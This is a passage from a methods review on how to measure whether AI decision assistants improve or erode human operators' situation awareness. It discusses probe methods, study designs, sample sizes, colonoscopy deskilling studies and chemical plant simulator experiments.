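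Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, set out to estimate SA itself. They started from 212 reports of events at Chinese nuclear plants between 2007 and 2021. Five experts rated each event on 11 factors, including training, teamwork, procedures and stress. Experts also compared the factors' importance, and the researchers converted these comparisons into the probabilities of a Bayesian network. During a simulated accident, the network updates its estimates of stress from skin conductance and of attention from pupil size. It then calculates the probability that the operators have adequate SA.

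The researchers tested the model with 41 participants, 33 of them licensed operators, who dealt with a simulated leak from the reactor's cooling circuit into a steam generator. The model's estimates differed from the SAGAT scores by only about 2%, but those scores hardly changed, falling from 0.791 to 0.778. The estimates were about 0.016 too low throughout, so a constant estimate of 0.78 would have been more accurate. The comparison also lists SAGAT scores for four points in the scenario, although the simulation paused only twice. Only one of the 46 questions concerned the future, asking whether the reactor would shut down, so the test could hardly assess projection.

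A separate neural network predicts SART ratings from the 11 factors, with an average error of 13.8% for overall SA. Chen and colleagues conclude that it can replace the questionnaire, but even a perfect prediction of SART would only reproduce the operators' ratings of their own awareness. The two parts of the framework therefore rest on expert judgement and self-ratings, and only the weak SAGAT check uses measured awareness.

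Another problem is that the rating scale gives its most favourable rating to high automation with human oversight, so the assumption that automation helps is built into the model. An evaluation of an assistant needs to test that assumption. A model suited to such an evaluation would have to be trained on probe scores from both assisted and unaided trials, and then predict the scores of operators who were not in the training data.

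### The methods side by side

| Method | What it measures | Disturbance to the task | Use in live operation | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator forecasts | How correct and how early predictions are | Low to moderate | Possible, but prevented events are hard to score | The operator can copy the assistant's forecast |
| SAGAT | Knowledge the operator can recall | High, because the task stops | No | Questions can direct attention; recall may miss what experts know |
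| SPAM | How quickly the operator can give a correct answer | Moderate | Limited, in quiet periods | The answer may be on the assistant's screen |
| SART | The operator's opinion of demand, attention and understanding | None during the task | Yes | Lower workload raises the score |
| Observer ratings | Visible signs of awareness | Low | Yes | Thinking is invisible, and observers have expectations |
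| Eye tracking | Where, when and how long the operator looks | Low | Possible | Looking is not understanding |
| Heart rate, skin conductance, EEG | Mainly arousal, stress and mental effort | Low to moderate, because of the sensors | Possible for heart and skin, difficult for EEG | The signals do not show what the operator knows |
| Control logs | Actions, alarms and results | None | Yes | Good advice can produce good results without awareness |
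| Model-based estimates | An estimate of the training target, such as probe scores or self-ratings | Depends on the inputs | Possible | Often trained on something other than measured SA |

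## Study designs that can show a change

A grid operator who answers 75% of the probes correctly with the assistant might have answered 60% without it, or 90%. The assistant's effect on situation awareness (SA) is the difference between the operator's score with the assistant and the score the same operator would have got without it on the same evening. The evaluator cannot observe both scores, because an operator who repeats an evening already knows how it ends, so the second run would test memory as well as awareness. The evaluator has to estimate the missing score from another operator, another evening or an earlier month, and any of these can differ for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

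### Separate groups, crossovers and staged rollouts

A study with separate groups randomly assigns operators to work with or without the assistant and gives both groups the same scenarios. Nobody sees a scenario twice, and the unaided operators have never used the assistant, so it can't have changed their habits. However, the differences between operators are often larger than the assistant's likely effect. If one group of ten happens to include three more veterans than the other, the difference in experience can be mistaken for an effect of the assistant or hide a real one.

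In a crossover, each operator works both with and without the assistant, so differences in experience largely cancel out. The evaluator needs two matched evenings, A and B, and has to vary both which evening comes with the assistant and which comes first:

| Group | First session | Second session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Evening A, assisted | Evening B, unaided |
| 2 | Evening A, unaided | Evening B, assisted |
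| 3 | Evening B, assisted | Evening A, unaided |
| 4 | Evening B, unaided | Evening A, assisted |

If evening B is harder, this affects the conditions with and without the assistant equally. Practice in the first session also benefits both equally. The same principle works with more conditions. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a classroom experiment in which 69 participants played a stock management game once with each of three forms of AI help, randomly assigned. The experiment produced 187 results instead of the expected 207, so an evaluator who wants a balanced order should plan for dropouts.

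Varying the order does not remove a carry-over that works in only one direction. An operator who starts with the assistant may learn from its 24-hour table to check the evening peak early, and then do the same in the unaided trial. This raises the unaided score, so the assistant seems to help less than it does. A week's break between sessions won't solve this, because the operator will still remember the idea. If the evaluator suspects a strong carry-over, the first sessions alone still give a fair comparison, but the study then compares separate groups of operators.

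Switching the advice on and off at random from one decision to the next saves time, but it can bias the estimates. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) shows that this happens when people increasingly rely on the advice, start to ignore it, or gradually learn when to trust it. A controller who has just had help with nine conflicts may handle the tenth differently from one who has never had any. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice that the paper reviews, only 51 dealt with the effects of repeated exposure.

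To find out what happens in working control rooms, the company can install the assistant in stages, taking desks or sites in random order. Suppose six control rooms get it in pairs, in March, June and September. In April, the evaluator can compare the two rooms that have it with the four still waiting, in the same season. The order has to be random because rooms that volunteer to go first probably have the most enthusiastic staff. The number of rooms with the assistant rises until September, when all six have it, so the analysis also has to allow for the month. Otherwise, a general improvement over the year could be mistaken for an effect of the assistant. With only six rooms, the departure of one good supervisor could also distort the result.

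Nobody can freeze a live grid, so the operators would answer the probes in a simulator at each stage. Green and colleagues similarly suggest using short simulator sessions in military trials to supplement a realistic mission that testers don't want to interrupt.

### What to compare the assistant with

"Without the assistant" should mean with the tools that operators have now. Grid operators already have forecasts, alarms and a simulator for trying out plans. An evaluator who removed these tools from the unaided trials would credit the assistant with their effects. Green and colleagues likewise recommend comparing awareness under a new system with awareness under the system it replaces. Staffing should also be realistic. If the company plans to let one operator cover two desks once the assistant is in use, the assisted trials should be staffed that way.

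An assistant usually comes with a new display, which may improve awareness by itself. An operator could learn a lot from the hourly table in GridOptions even if the software recommended nothing. The evaluator can separate the effect of the display from that of the advice by adding a condition with the same display but no advice. Suppose operators answer 70% of the probes correctly with their current tools, 77% with the new display alone and 75% with the display and the advice. The display and advice together improve on the current tools, but the display produced all of the gain, and the advice may have lowered the score by two points.

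*Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of 92 participants running a simulated chemical plant in four groups, each with more support than the one before. The first had no alarm prioritisation, the second had it along with paper procedures, the third had the procedures on screen, and the fourth also had an AI system that recommended actions. The third group is the right baseline for the AI, because a comparison with the first would also attribute to the AI the effects of better alarms and easier access to procedures. Even this comparison is flawed for measuring awareness, because the groups were probed at different moments. The other groups answered probes at set times, mainly in minutes 6, 8 and 12, while the AI group answered them right after certain actions, when the relevant readings may still have been fresh in their minds.

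The software should keep running in the unaided trials, with its output hidden. Wang and Baiocchi point out that researchers can then record what it would have recommended. An evaluator can use this record to identify the moments when the advice was wrong, or would have been, and compare the operators' awareness at those moments with and without the software's advice.

### Trials that reveal hidden losses

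Planted failures separate operators who understand the grid from those who merely follow good advice:

| Failure | Example on the grid | Loss it can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong advice | The assistant rates a line as safe because its maintenance list is out of date | The operator no longer checks the advice against the displays |
| Missing advice | No warning appears for a line that will overload at 19:00 | The operator takes silence to mean that all is well |
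| Switch-off | The assistant's screen goes blank at 17:00 while loadings are rising | The operator cannot carry on from their own knowledge |
| Event outside its scope | A substation's voltage falls, but the assistant forecasts only line loadings | The operator has stopped watching what the assistant does not cover |

Each failure needs to be compared with unaided performance, because the event might be hard for anyone to handle. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, included this comparison in an experiment with 56 engineering students, who supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The students worked through five 40-minute blocks, each containing six faults of matched type and difficulty. In the first and last blocks, everyone diagnosed the faults unaided. In the middle three blocks, three groups of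 14 had an automated aid that named the fault, while a fourth group continued without one.

The aid was right 18 times in a row and then gave a wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. In the unaided group, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not hard to diagnose. The researchers had told the aided students that the aid was not perfectly reliable and that they should check its diagnoses.

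The last block worked as a switch-off trial. The students who had used an aid found faults faster than in the first block, but by then they had practised for hours. The harm was clearer in how long they let the oxygen level stay out of range. On this measure, students whose aid had only given a diagnosis or a list of repair steps had improved a lot since the first block, while those whose aid had also carried out the repairs did slightly worse than at the start. Part of the harm to the second group was improvement they did not make, which comparing only their own scores before and after would have missed.

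A failure trial reveals more if evaluators also ask operators what they knew. In a second experiment with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation once each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings showed. Eleven students followed the wrong advice. Five of the eleven had opened every reading needed to detect the error, but four of those five could not correctly report what they had seen. An evaluator who had only the control log would have counted those four as careful checkers.

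Assistants can also get worse gradually, for example when a grid changes and nobody updates the model. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people worked with an aid that started out 75% or 90% reliable and then lost 0%, 5% or 10% of its reliability. It estimates, at five points between 20 and 100 trials, how large a loss has to be before half of the participants report a failure. The condition with no loss is essential because some people will report a decline that hasn't happened. A grid assistant that recommends one plan an evening would take months to produce 100 cases, so an evaluator would have to present a compressed series.

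### Only one first failure

There is no general rule for how many failures an evaluator can plant before operators start to expect them, and one may be enough. In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, only 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. The first group's trust recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they went on checking more thoroughly than the others, so a run of correct advice does not make a later failure as unexpected as the first.

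The evaluator should expect only the assistant's first failure to truly surprise each operator, and should therefore put the most important failure first. Later failures show how operators behave once they know that the assistant can fail. Operators would eventually learn this at work too, so both results matter.

A first failure usually produces a single yes or no from each person, which is very little information. Six of the 14 students with the simplest aid followed the wrong diagnosis, which is 43%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 71%. If 40% of assisted operators and 20% of unaided ones miss a failure, a study would need roughly 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The evaluator can get more information from each failure by also recording how long operators take to notice it, and how likely they think an overload is just before and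 just after the wrong advice.

In a control room with eight senior operators, one who talks about the failure trials could spoil the surprise for the other seven. The evaluator can run these trials within a day or two and ask participants not to discuss them until everyone has finished. Before the trials, the evaluator should tell all participants that the assistant can be wrong, as they would be told at work. Afterwards, the evaluator should tell them which advice was deliberately wrong, so that they don't return to work with a false idea of how reliable the assistant is.

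### What changes over months

A trial on an operator's first day with an assistant can overestimate or underestimate the assistant's lasting effect on situation awareness. In the first week, some operators examine every recommendation because it is new, which could raise their awareness for a while. Others focus so much on the unfamiliar screen that they neglect the grid, and improve once they know where everything is. Over months, checking may become superficial and unaided skills may fade.

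Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that separate these developments. Their definitions concern the results of decisions, but they also work for probe scores. Suppose an evaluator tests four groups of operators six months after a rollout began:

| Experience with the assistant | Assistant on the test day | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Off | 70% |
| None | On | 78% |
| Six months | On | 74% |
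| Six months | Off | 62% |

The immediate effect is the change when a newcomer gets the assistant, 78 − 70 = +8 points. The habituation effect is the change that comes with repeated use, 74 − 78 = −4 points. Their sum is the global effect of +4 points, the difference between always having the assistant and never having it. The skilling effect is the difference between experienced users who lose the assistant and operators who never had it, 62 − 70 = −8 points. A one-day trial would measure only the immediate effect, and a long trial with two groups would measure only the global effect. Both would miss the skilling effect, which is the one that matters when the assistant fails.

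Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped double wedge design to estimate all four effects. Some operators have the assistant throughout, some never have it, some get it at staggered dates, and the rest start with it and lose it at staggered dates. Their calculations assume that the software stays the same, but a company will want to update it during a year-long rollout. The evaluator should at least record which version each operator used and, if possible, delay large updates until after a round of tests.

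A control room that can't withdraw the assistant from daily work can test operators without it in a simulator. Each operator works through a new but equally difficult evening scenario before the rollout and then at fixed intervals. Operators who are still waiting for the assistant have to take the same tests, because an easier scenario or growing familiarity with the simulator could otherwise hide a loss of skill.

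### The colonoscopy studies

In medicine, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tried to measure such a loss in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to spot polyps. After that, the AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers looked only at examinations without AI, in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies with the system in place, to give the doctors time to get used to it.

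The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the drop.

Other changes might explain the fall in the detection rate. The study had no comparison clinics without AI, and the two periods fell in different seasons. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, after which the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have had less time for each patient, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. Patients in the second period were slightly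 younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The largest drops came at the two clinics with the highest initial rates, where some decline was likely anyway if those rates had been high partly by chance.

The decline may also reflect reduced attention rather than lost skill. Doctors who are used to having polyps marked on the screen may search less attentively on a day without the marks, even though they could find the polyps if they tried. The difference hardly matters to a patient on that day, but it affects the choice of remedy, because a reminder might restore attention, while lost skill needs practice.

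The Polish figures also show how a comparison can mislead if it starts after the assistant is in use. After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it, so it seemed to add almost three points. But the rate with AI was about three points lower than the 28.4% from before the introduction, although that difference was not statistically significant. A control room that first tests its operators a year after the rollout could make the same mistake, so the baseline test has to come before anyone uses the assistant, while unaided scores can't yet have fallen because of it.

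*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill this way. A Norwegian trial has since tested it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The trial measured the share of examinations with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a separate colonoscopy study, also calls the evidence reassuring.

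The Norwegian result makes a large and general loss of skill less likely, but it does not rule out a moderate one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors started the last phase on average 17 months after the first, and what they learned in that time could have offset a loss. Three of the seven did only 56 examinations between them in that phase. Like the Polish study, the trial had no group that worked without AI throughout. A random, staged rollout in a control room could avoid that problem, although there would be far fewer events to count.

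### How many operators

The size of a study depends on the smallest effect it should detect, usually expressed in standard deviations. If operators' probe scores have a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, a standardised difference (d) of 0.5 means eight points. For two separate groups, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the approximate number is:

People per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 15.7 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 63

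The exact calculation gives 64, or 128 operators in total. In a crossover, what matters is how much the difference between each operator's two scores varies. This depends on the correlation r between the scores:

d for the differences = d ÷ √(2 × (1 − r))

People in total ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (d for the differences)²

With r = 0.5, the two values of d are equal and the approximation gives 31 people, while the exact number is 34. The study needs about 53 people if the scores correlate at 0.2 and about 15 if they correlate at 0.8. Brysbaert (2019), in *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, warns against choosing a convenient correlation. For an effect of 0.4, a standard calculator gives 52 people if the user enters 0.5 for r, but only eight if the user enters 0.95.

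The evaluator cannot rely on a small pilot study to estimate the expected effect. In Brysbaert's example, older adults know more words on average than younger ones, but studies with about 20 people have produced effects from −1.5 to +2.5. The evaluator should instead determine the smallest loss that would matter in the control room and plan the study to detect it. Showing that an assistant causes no relevant loss takes even more people, and the company must set a limit for acceptable loss in advance.

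Few control rooms can spare 34 licensed operators, and the GridOptions user study had eight. A crossover with eight people and a correlation of 0.5 has 80% power only for effects larger than one standard deviation, or more than 16 points in this example. The evaluator can recruit from several companies and get more precise scores by giving each operator more questions and more evenings. Brysbaert cites an experiment in which an effect rose from 0.08 to 0.9 standard deviations when each participant responded to 210 words per condition. The gain will be smaller for grid scenarios because they take hours, and ten more questions about the same overload add less precision than ten about a new one.

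Students are much easier to find than licensed operators. They can show whether a question is clear, whether two evenings are equally hard and whether a display misleads people who have learned the basics. Manzey and colleagues' engineering students needed a practice session of several hours before they could run the life-support system. But students can't lose skills that take years to build, and they may benefit from different things than experienced operators do. In the Norwegian trial, the AI helped the less experienced doctors and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. Testing only the less experienced doctors would have overstated how useful the AI was to the clinic's senior staff. A result from students can justify a test with licensed operators but can't replace it.

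Eight operators who answer 48 questions each give 384 answers, but these answers are not independent, because a strong operator does well on most questions. A mixed model accounts for this by estimating the assistant's average effect together with the differences between operators and between questions. Pedersen and colleagues used one to allow for the differences between their 13 doctors. The model should also let the assistant's effect vary between operators. It can't estimate that variation well with only eight operators, so the evaluator should publish each operator's result too.

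Preregistration means publicly recording the main comparison and the analysis before collecting data, as the researchers did for the stock management game. Brysbaert describes a simulation that shows why this matters, with three real, medium-sized effects but only ten people per group. At least one effect was significant in 71% of the simulated studies, and all three were significant in only 4%. An evaluator who tests an assistant on perception, comprehension and projection with a handful of operators will probably find something to report, but repeating the study might well produce a different finding.

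### A protocol for a grid assistant

The plan below is for an assistant like GridOptions that forecasts line loadings and recommends switching plans. The plan mainly tests whether operators predict the next few hours on the grid better or worse with the assistant than with their current tools.

Thirty-six licensed operators from several companies take part, two more than the sample size calculation requires, because 36 allows a balanced order. They work on a fictional grid, so that nobody has the advantage of already knowing it, and train on it for two days. They also practise with the assistant until they can say what it forecasts and what it doesn't. Students test the material beforehand, but their scores are left out of the results.

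| Session | Condition | Main measurements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 3 | Current tools, new display without advice, and new display with advice, one per session | Four freezes with 12 questions each |
| 4 | Half of the operators with advice, which is wrong once, and half with the display alone | Probability given for the overload; one freeze after the decision |
| 5 | The same halves, with a missing warning, a voltage problem and a switch-off | Time to notice; corrective action; a freeze at the switch-off |
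| Every six months | One unaided and one assisted evening | As in sessions 1 to 3 |

**Scenarios and order.** Engineers build three evening scenarios from real congested days. Each contains an overload that develops after 17:00 and a voltage problem that the assistant does not forecast. The simulator skips quiet periods, so an evening takes about two hours. Six orders of the three conditions and three rotations of the evenings make 18 combinations. Two operators complete each combination, so every condition occurs equally often with every evening and in every session. For air traffic control, evaluators might not have to write scenarios from scratch. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) tests AI controllers with a simulator curriculum that the regulator has certified for human trainees, and uses expert instructors as assessors.

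The questions' wording and the freeze times are the same in all conditions. Each freeze has 12 questions, six about the coming hours and six about the present state and its meaning. Each set of six has three questions about line loadings and three about voltages. Over the four freezes in an evening, each operator answers 24 questions about the future, and the share they answer correctly is the main score. Operators also estimate the probability of an overload at three fixed times. In half of the assisted evenings, they give an additional estimate each time before the advice appears.

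In the failure trials, the first failure comes in session 4, after an hour of correct advice and without any earlier questions that could have kept the operators alert. The assistant misses a maintenance outage, which is visible on the normal displays, and recommends a plan that will overload a line. Eighteen operators, chosen at random, get this advice, and the other 18 do not. With groups this small, comparing how many operators miss the overload can reveal only a very large difference, such as 55% against 10%, so the planned comparison uses the probability that operators give for the overload. In session 5, the order of the three failures varies. At the switch-off, the new display goes blank for all operators, and they continue with their current tools.

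The companies then introduce the assistant on three dates, six months apart, and randomly assign each shift team to one of them. All 36 operators return to the simulator just before the first date and every six months after that, for two years. Six months after the first date, 12 operators have used the assistant for six months and 24 have not. Even after adjusting for earlier scores, a comparison of these two groups can detect only losses of nearly one standard deviation or more. Adding data from later visits, or from other companies that repeat the test with the same scenarios, may make smaller losses detectable.

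**Analysis.** The evaluator registers the analysis plan before the first session. The main analysis is a mixed model of the answers about the future, with condition, session, evening and topic as predictors. The model also allows for differences between operators, between questions and in how strongly each operator responds to the assistant. It compares the new display with advice against the current tools and reports the difference with its 95% confidence interval. Planned secondary analyses compare the display with and without advice, and estimate the effect separately for loadings and voltages. All operators stay in the analysis, including those who ignored the advice. If scores from the two conditions correlate at 0.3 instead of 0.5, the smallest effect the study can reliably detect rises from 0.48 to 0.57 standard deviations. The evaluator should then report the larger figure next to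 any result that is not significant.

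## The chemical plant simulator experiments

Researchers in Turin and Dublin have tested an AI assistant on a simulated chemical plant. People with the assistant acted much faster than people without it, but scored lower on situation awareness (SA). The lower scores are hard to interpret because the two groups answered partly different questions, at different times.

### The plant, the faults and the participants

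The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. It has six sections and 80 alarms, including irrelevant ones that the researchers added to imitate a real control room. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, describe the full experiment with 92 participants, aged 25 on average. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, and a few were doctoral students or professors. After 30 to 45 minutes of training, everyone dealt with three faults in the same order, for 15 to 18 minutes each:

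1. The automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails. Nitrogen stops flowing in while the pump keeps drawing methanol out, so the pressure drops. The participant has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
2. The main nitrogen supply fails. The participant has to switch to a backup, which takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump in the meantime.
3. A temperature controller in the heat recovery section fails, and adjusting the cooling water by hand does not help. The participant has to call a supervisor, who sends someone to the site, and must keep the reactor from overheating until the repair is done. Many other alarms go off at the same time.

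The four groups had increasing levels of support, from unprioritised alarms and paper procedures to on-screen procedures with the assistant. In the first scenario, the groups rated how well they were helped to tell urgent alarms from others. The first group, without prioritised alarms, gave a rating of 2.8 out of 5, while the second group, which had them, gave 4.4. The third and fourth groups had the same on-screen procedures, but only the fourth also had the assistant's advice. These two groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the alarms and procedures.

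These ratings do not measure awareness. The awareness results below compare the third and fourth groups, whose screens differed only in the box with the assistant's suggestions.

### How the assistant arrives at its advice

The assistant uses a dynamic influence diagram, a network of probabilities that connects readings, possible faults, actions and the costs of accidents, and repeats this network for each of the next ten minutes. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, explain how it detects a fault by looking for readings that do not fit together:

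Conflict = log [P(reading 1) × P(reading 2) × … ÷ P(all readings together)]

In a hypothetical example, the nitrogen control is in automatic mode 90% of the time, the nitrogen flow is low 5% of the time, and both are true 1% of the time. The product of the separate probabilities is 0.045, which is 4.5 times the joint probability, so the logarithm is positive and the assistant detects a conflict. It then tests possible faults. If assuming a broken control valve makes the logarithm negative, the assistant accepts that diagnosis.

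To choose an action, the assistant multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A tank explosion, for example, counts as a loss of about a million dollars. In the first scenario, this calculation gives a range of 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour for the manual nitrogen flow. A second program, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in the simulator), then proposes an exact figure, 5.6. If that figure fell outside the range, the assistant would show only the range.

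The assistant shows the participant the fault, its possible consequences and a short list of steps. It chooses these steps by calculating ten minutes ahead, but it does not display what would follow from each choice, which Mietkiewicz and colleagues propose as one of several additions. The assistant therefore does much of the projection itself and does not necessarily pass it on to the participant.

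The researchers built the assistant's model around the three test scenarios, so it already included the faults. Even so, the assistant's first diagnosis in the second scenario was wrong. It attributed the problem to the control valve, checked again after ten seconds, found that the conflict persisted and only then identified the failed nitrogen supply.

### Faster action and lower awareness scores

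Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 23 people without the assistant and 25 with it. They had usable performance data from 21 in each group. Reaction time is the time until the first control action, such as switching the nitrogen valve to manual, and response time is the time until the participant makes the main adjustment:

| Scenario and measure | Without assistant | With assistant | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
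| 1, reaction time | 276 s | 107 s | below 0.01 |
| 1, response time | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
| 2, reaction time | 267 s | 63 s | below 0.01 |
| 2, response time | 361 s | 155 s | below 0.01 |
| 3, reaction time | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |
| 3, response time | 788 s | 680 s | 0.08 |

The assistant helped people start sooner on the two tank faults, but individual times varied a lot. In the first scenario, the assisted group's mean was 107 seconds, with a standard deviation of 131 seconds. Some participants evidently acted almost at once while others took several minutes, which fits the researchers' observation that many people in this group preferred the ordinary procedures.

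In the third scenario, the average times were shorter with the assistant, but the differences were not significant. The advice was also harder to carry out. The recommended cooling temperature kept rising and falling, so participants had to keep changing the setting while other alarms needed attention.

The SPAM scores went in the opposite direction. In this experiment, SPAM consisted of three spoken questions during each scenario, which gave scores for monitoring, planning and intervention and a combined index. The index, the monitoring score and the intervention score were all significantly lower with the assistant (p < 0.01 for each). The planning score was also lower, but not significantly (p = 0.09 in a rank test).

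The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly on any of the ten items of SART, the self-rating questionnaire. The groups may still have differed in how well informed they felt, because a comparison of 23 and 25 people has less than an 80% chance of detecting a difference smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations.

The paper's abstract reports a reduction in cognitive workload, but the overall workload index did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.21). Of the index's six parts, only frustration was significantly lower with the assistant (p = 0.02). If the assistant had no effect, six independent tests would still produce at least one result below p = 0.05 about 26% of the time. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also cite a lower heart rate, but this result was borderline significant and came from only 31 people. The assistant may have made the work less frustrating, but the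 questionnaire results are not good evidence that it reduced workload.

If the loss of awareness is real, it may be because the assistant lists only the necessary actions. The on-screen procedures cover troubleshooting, control and evaluation, so someone who follows them has to look for the cause and later check whether the action worked. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that this slower route gave people a better understanding of the situation. The eye-tracking results are consistent with this explanation, since the assisted group looked more at the suggestions and less at the procedures.

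### Different questions for the two groups

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, give the wording of the probes. In substance, they were:

| Probe | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, perception | Which of these alarms must you check first, and why? | What is the assistant's advice about? |
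| 2, understanding | Why is this alarm active, and what do you intend to do? | What was the suggestion, and was it clear what to do and why? |
| 3, projection | Now that you have done this, what will change in the system, and why? | The same question |

The paper prints the assistant group's versions in brackets after the ordinary ones, so this group may sometimes have heard both. If the bracketed version replaced the ordinary one, the first score compares the other group's knowledge of the plant with the assistant group's knowledge of the advice. A participant who ignored the suggestion box and correctly worked out which alarm mattered could get a low score for not knowing what the assistant had suggested. This could easily have happened, because some participants did not notice the suggestions at first, and others stopped using them when they seemed to conflict with the procedures.

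The questions also differ in difficulty. The ordinary first probe named two alarms, so a participant who guessed had an even chance of picking the right one, though not of explaining why. The assistant group had to describe the advice in their own words, but the advice was still on the screen, which should have made the question easier. The difference in wording could therefore raise or lower the scores.

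The timing of the questions is more likely to have put the assistant group at a disadvantage. Because the advice came early, this group got its first question as early as minute 2, sooner than the three minutes recommended before a first SAGAT freeze. Most other participants got theirs at about minute 6. If the reaction times and the probe times count from the same moment, people without the assistant had typically begun to act more than a minute before their first question. By then they had read the procedure and watched the pressure change. When first asked, some people with the assistant would still have been trying to understand what was happening.

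The scoring adds another uncertainty. The researchers rated the answers from 1 to 5 instead of timing them. They must have known which group they were questioning, since the questions differed. A researcher who expected the assistant to make people less attentive could have unintentionally rated a short answer more harshly.

These problems affect the third probe least, because both groups got the same question after they had acted. It therefore matters whether the significantly lower intervention score comes from this probe. Amazu and colleagues call the parts of the SPAM index perception, understanding and projection, while Mietkiewicz and colleagues call them monitoring, planning and intervention. If the two lists follow the same order, intervention is the projection score. The timing is also consistent with this, because the third question came after the intervention.

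This match is an inference, and one passage counts against it. When Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe what the three questions assess, they list the ability to foresee future states second and the complexity of the situation third. If that list follows the order of the questions, the planning score would measure projection, and planning did not differ significantly. The wording of the questions supports the original match more strongly, because the second question is about a cause and an intended action, and only the third is about what will change.

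If the inference is right, the best evidence of harm in this experiment concerns projection. People with the assistant were worse at explaining what their own action would do, even though everyone heard the same question. The difference in wording can't explain that, although earlier questioning and the researchers' expectations still could. A less worrying explanation is that the other group may have learned what to expect from the procedure's evaluation steps, which participants could keep on the screen while they answered. Their higher scores would then reflect better access to the answer, which is useful at work but is different from being able to predict the plant's behaviour unaided.

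### The paper that reports better awareness

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, seem to have found the opposite. Their abstract and conclusion say that the assistant increased situational awareness, but their results section reports lower SPAM and SART scores with it, and their discussion also describes awareness as lower.

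The paper by Abbas and colleagues uses the same groups as Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 23 people without the assistant and 25 with it, though it gives the total as 47 rather than 48. Abbas and colleagues rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1 within each scenario, then averaged the three scenarios for each person. The measurements in the two papers therefore agree, but the abstract of the second paper conflicts with its own results. The second paper also can't count as independent confirmation, because it analyses the same people.

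There are other reasons for caution. The journal version prints the SART formula with an equals sign where the first minus sign should be, making understanding equal to demand minus supply. This is probably a misprint. If the researchers did calculate the score that way, a lower score would mean that people had more attention to spare, not that they were less aware. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that overall performance was higher without the assistant, while the journal version reports that it was higher with it. In both versions, the consequences for the plant were about equally serious in the two groups, so acting sooner did not clearly lead to safer outcomes.

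Within the assistant group, Abbas and colleagues found that participants who accepted the advice more often, or kept closer to the recommended values, had higher SPAM scores. This correlation would appear even if they learned nothing about the plant from following the advice, because two of the three probes for this group were about the advice, and people who followed it were more likely to know what it said.

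In the third scenario, assisted participants acted less accurately and rated their workload higher when the number of alarms increased. A separate model in the same paper used the plant's logs to predict who would fail this scenario, with 95.8% accuracy, but participants can fail even when they are aware of the situation.

### Smaller pupils

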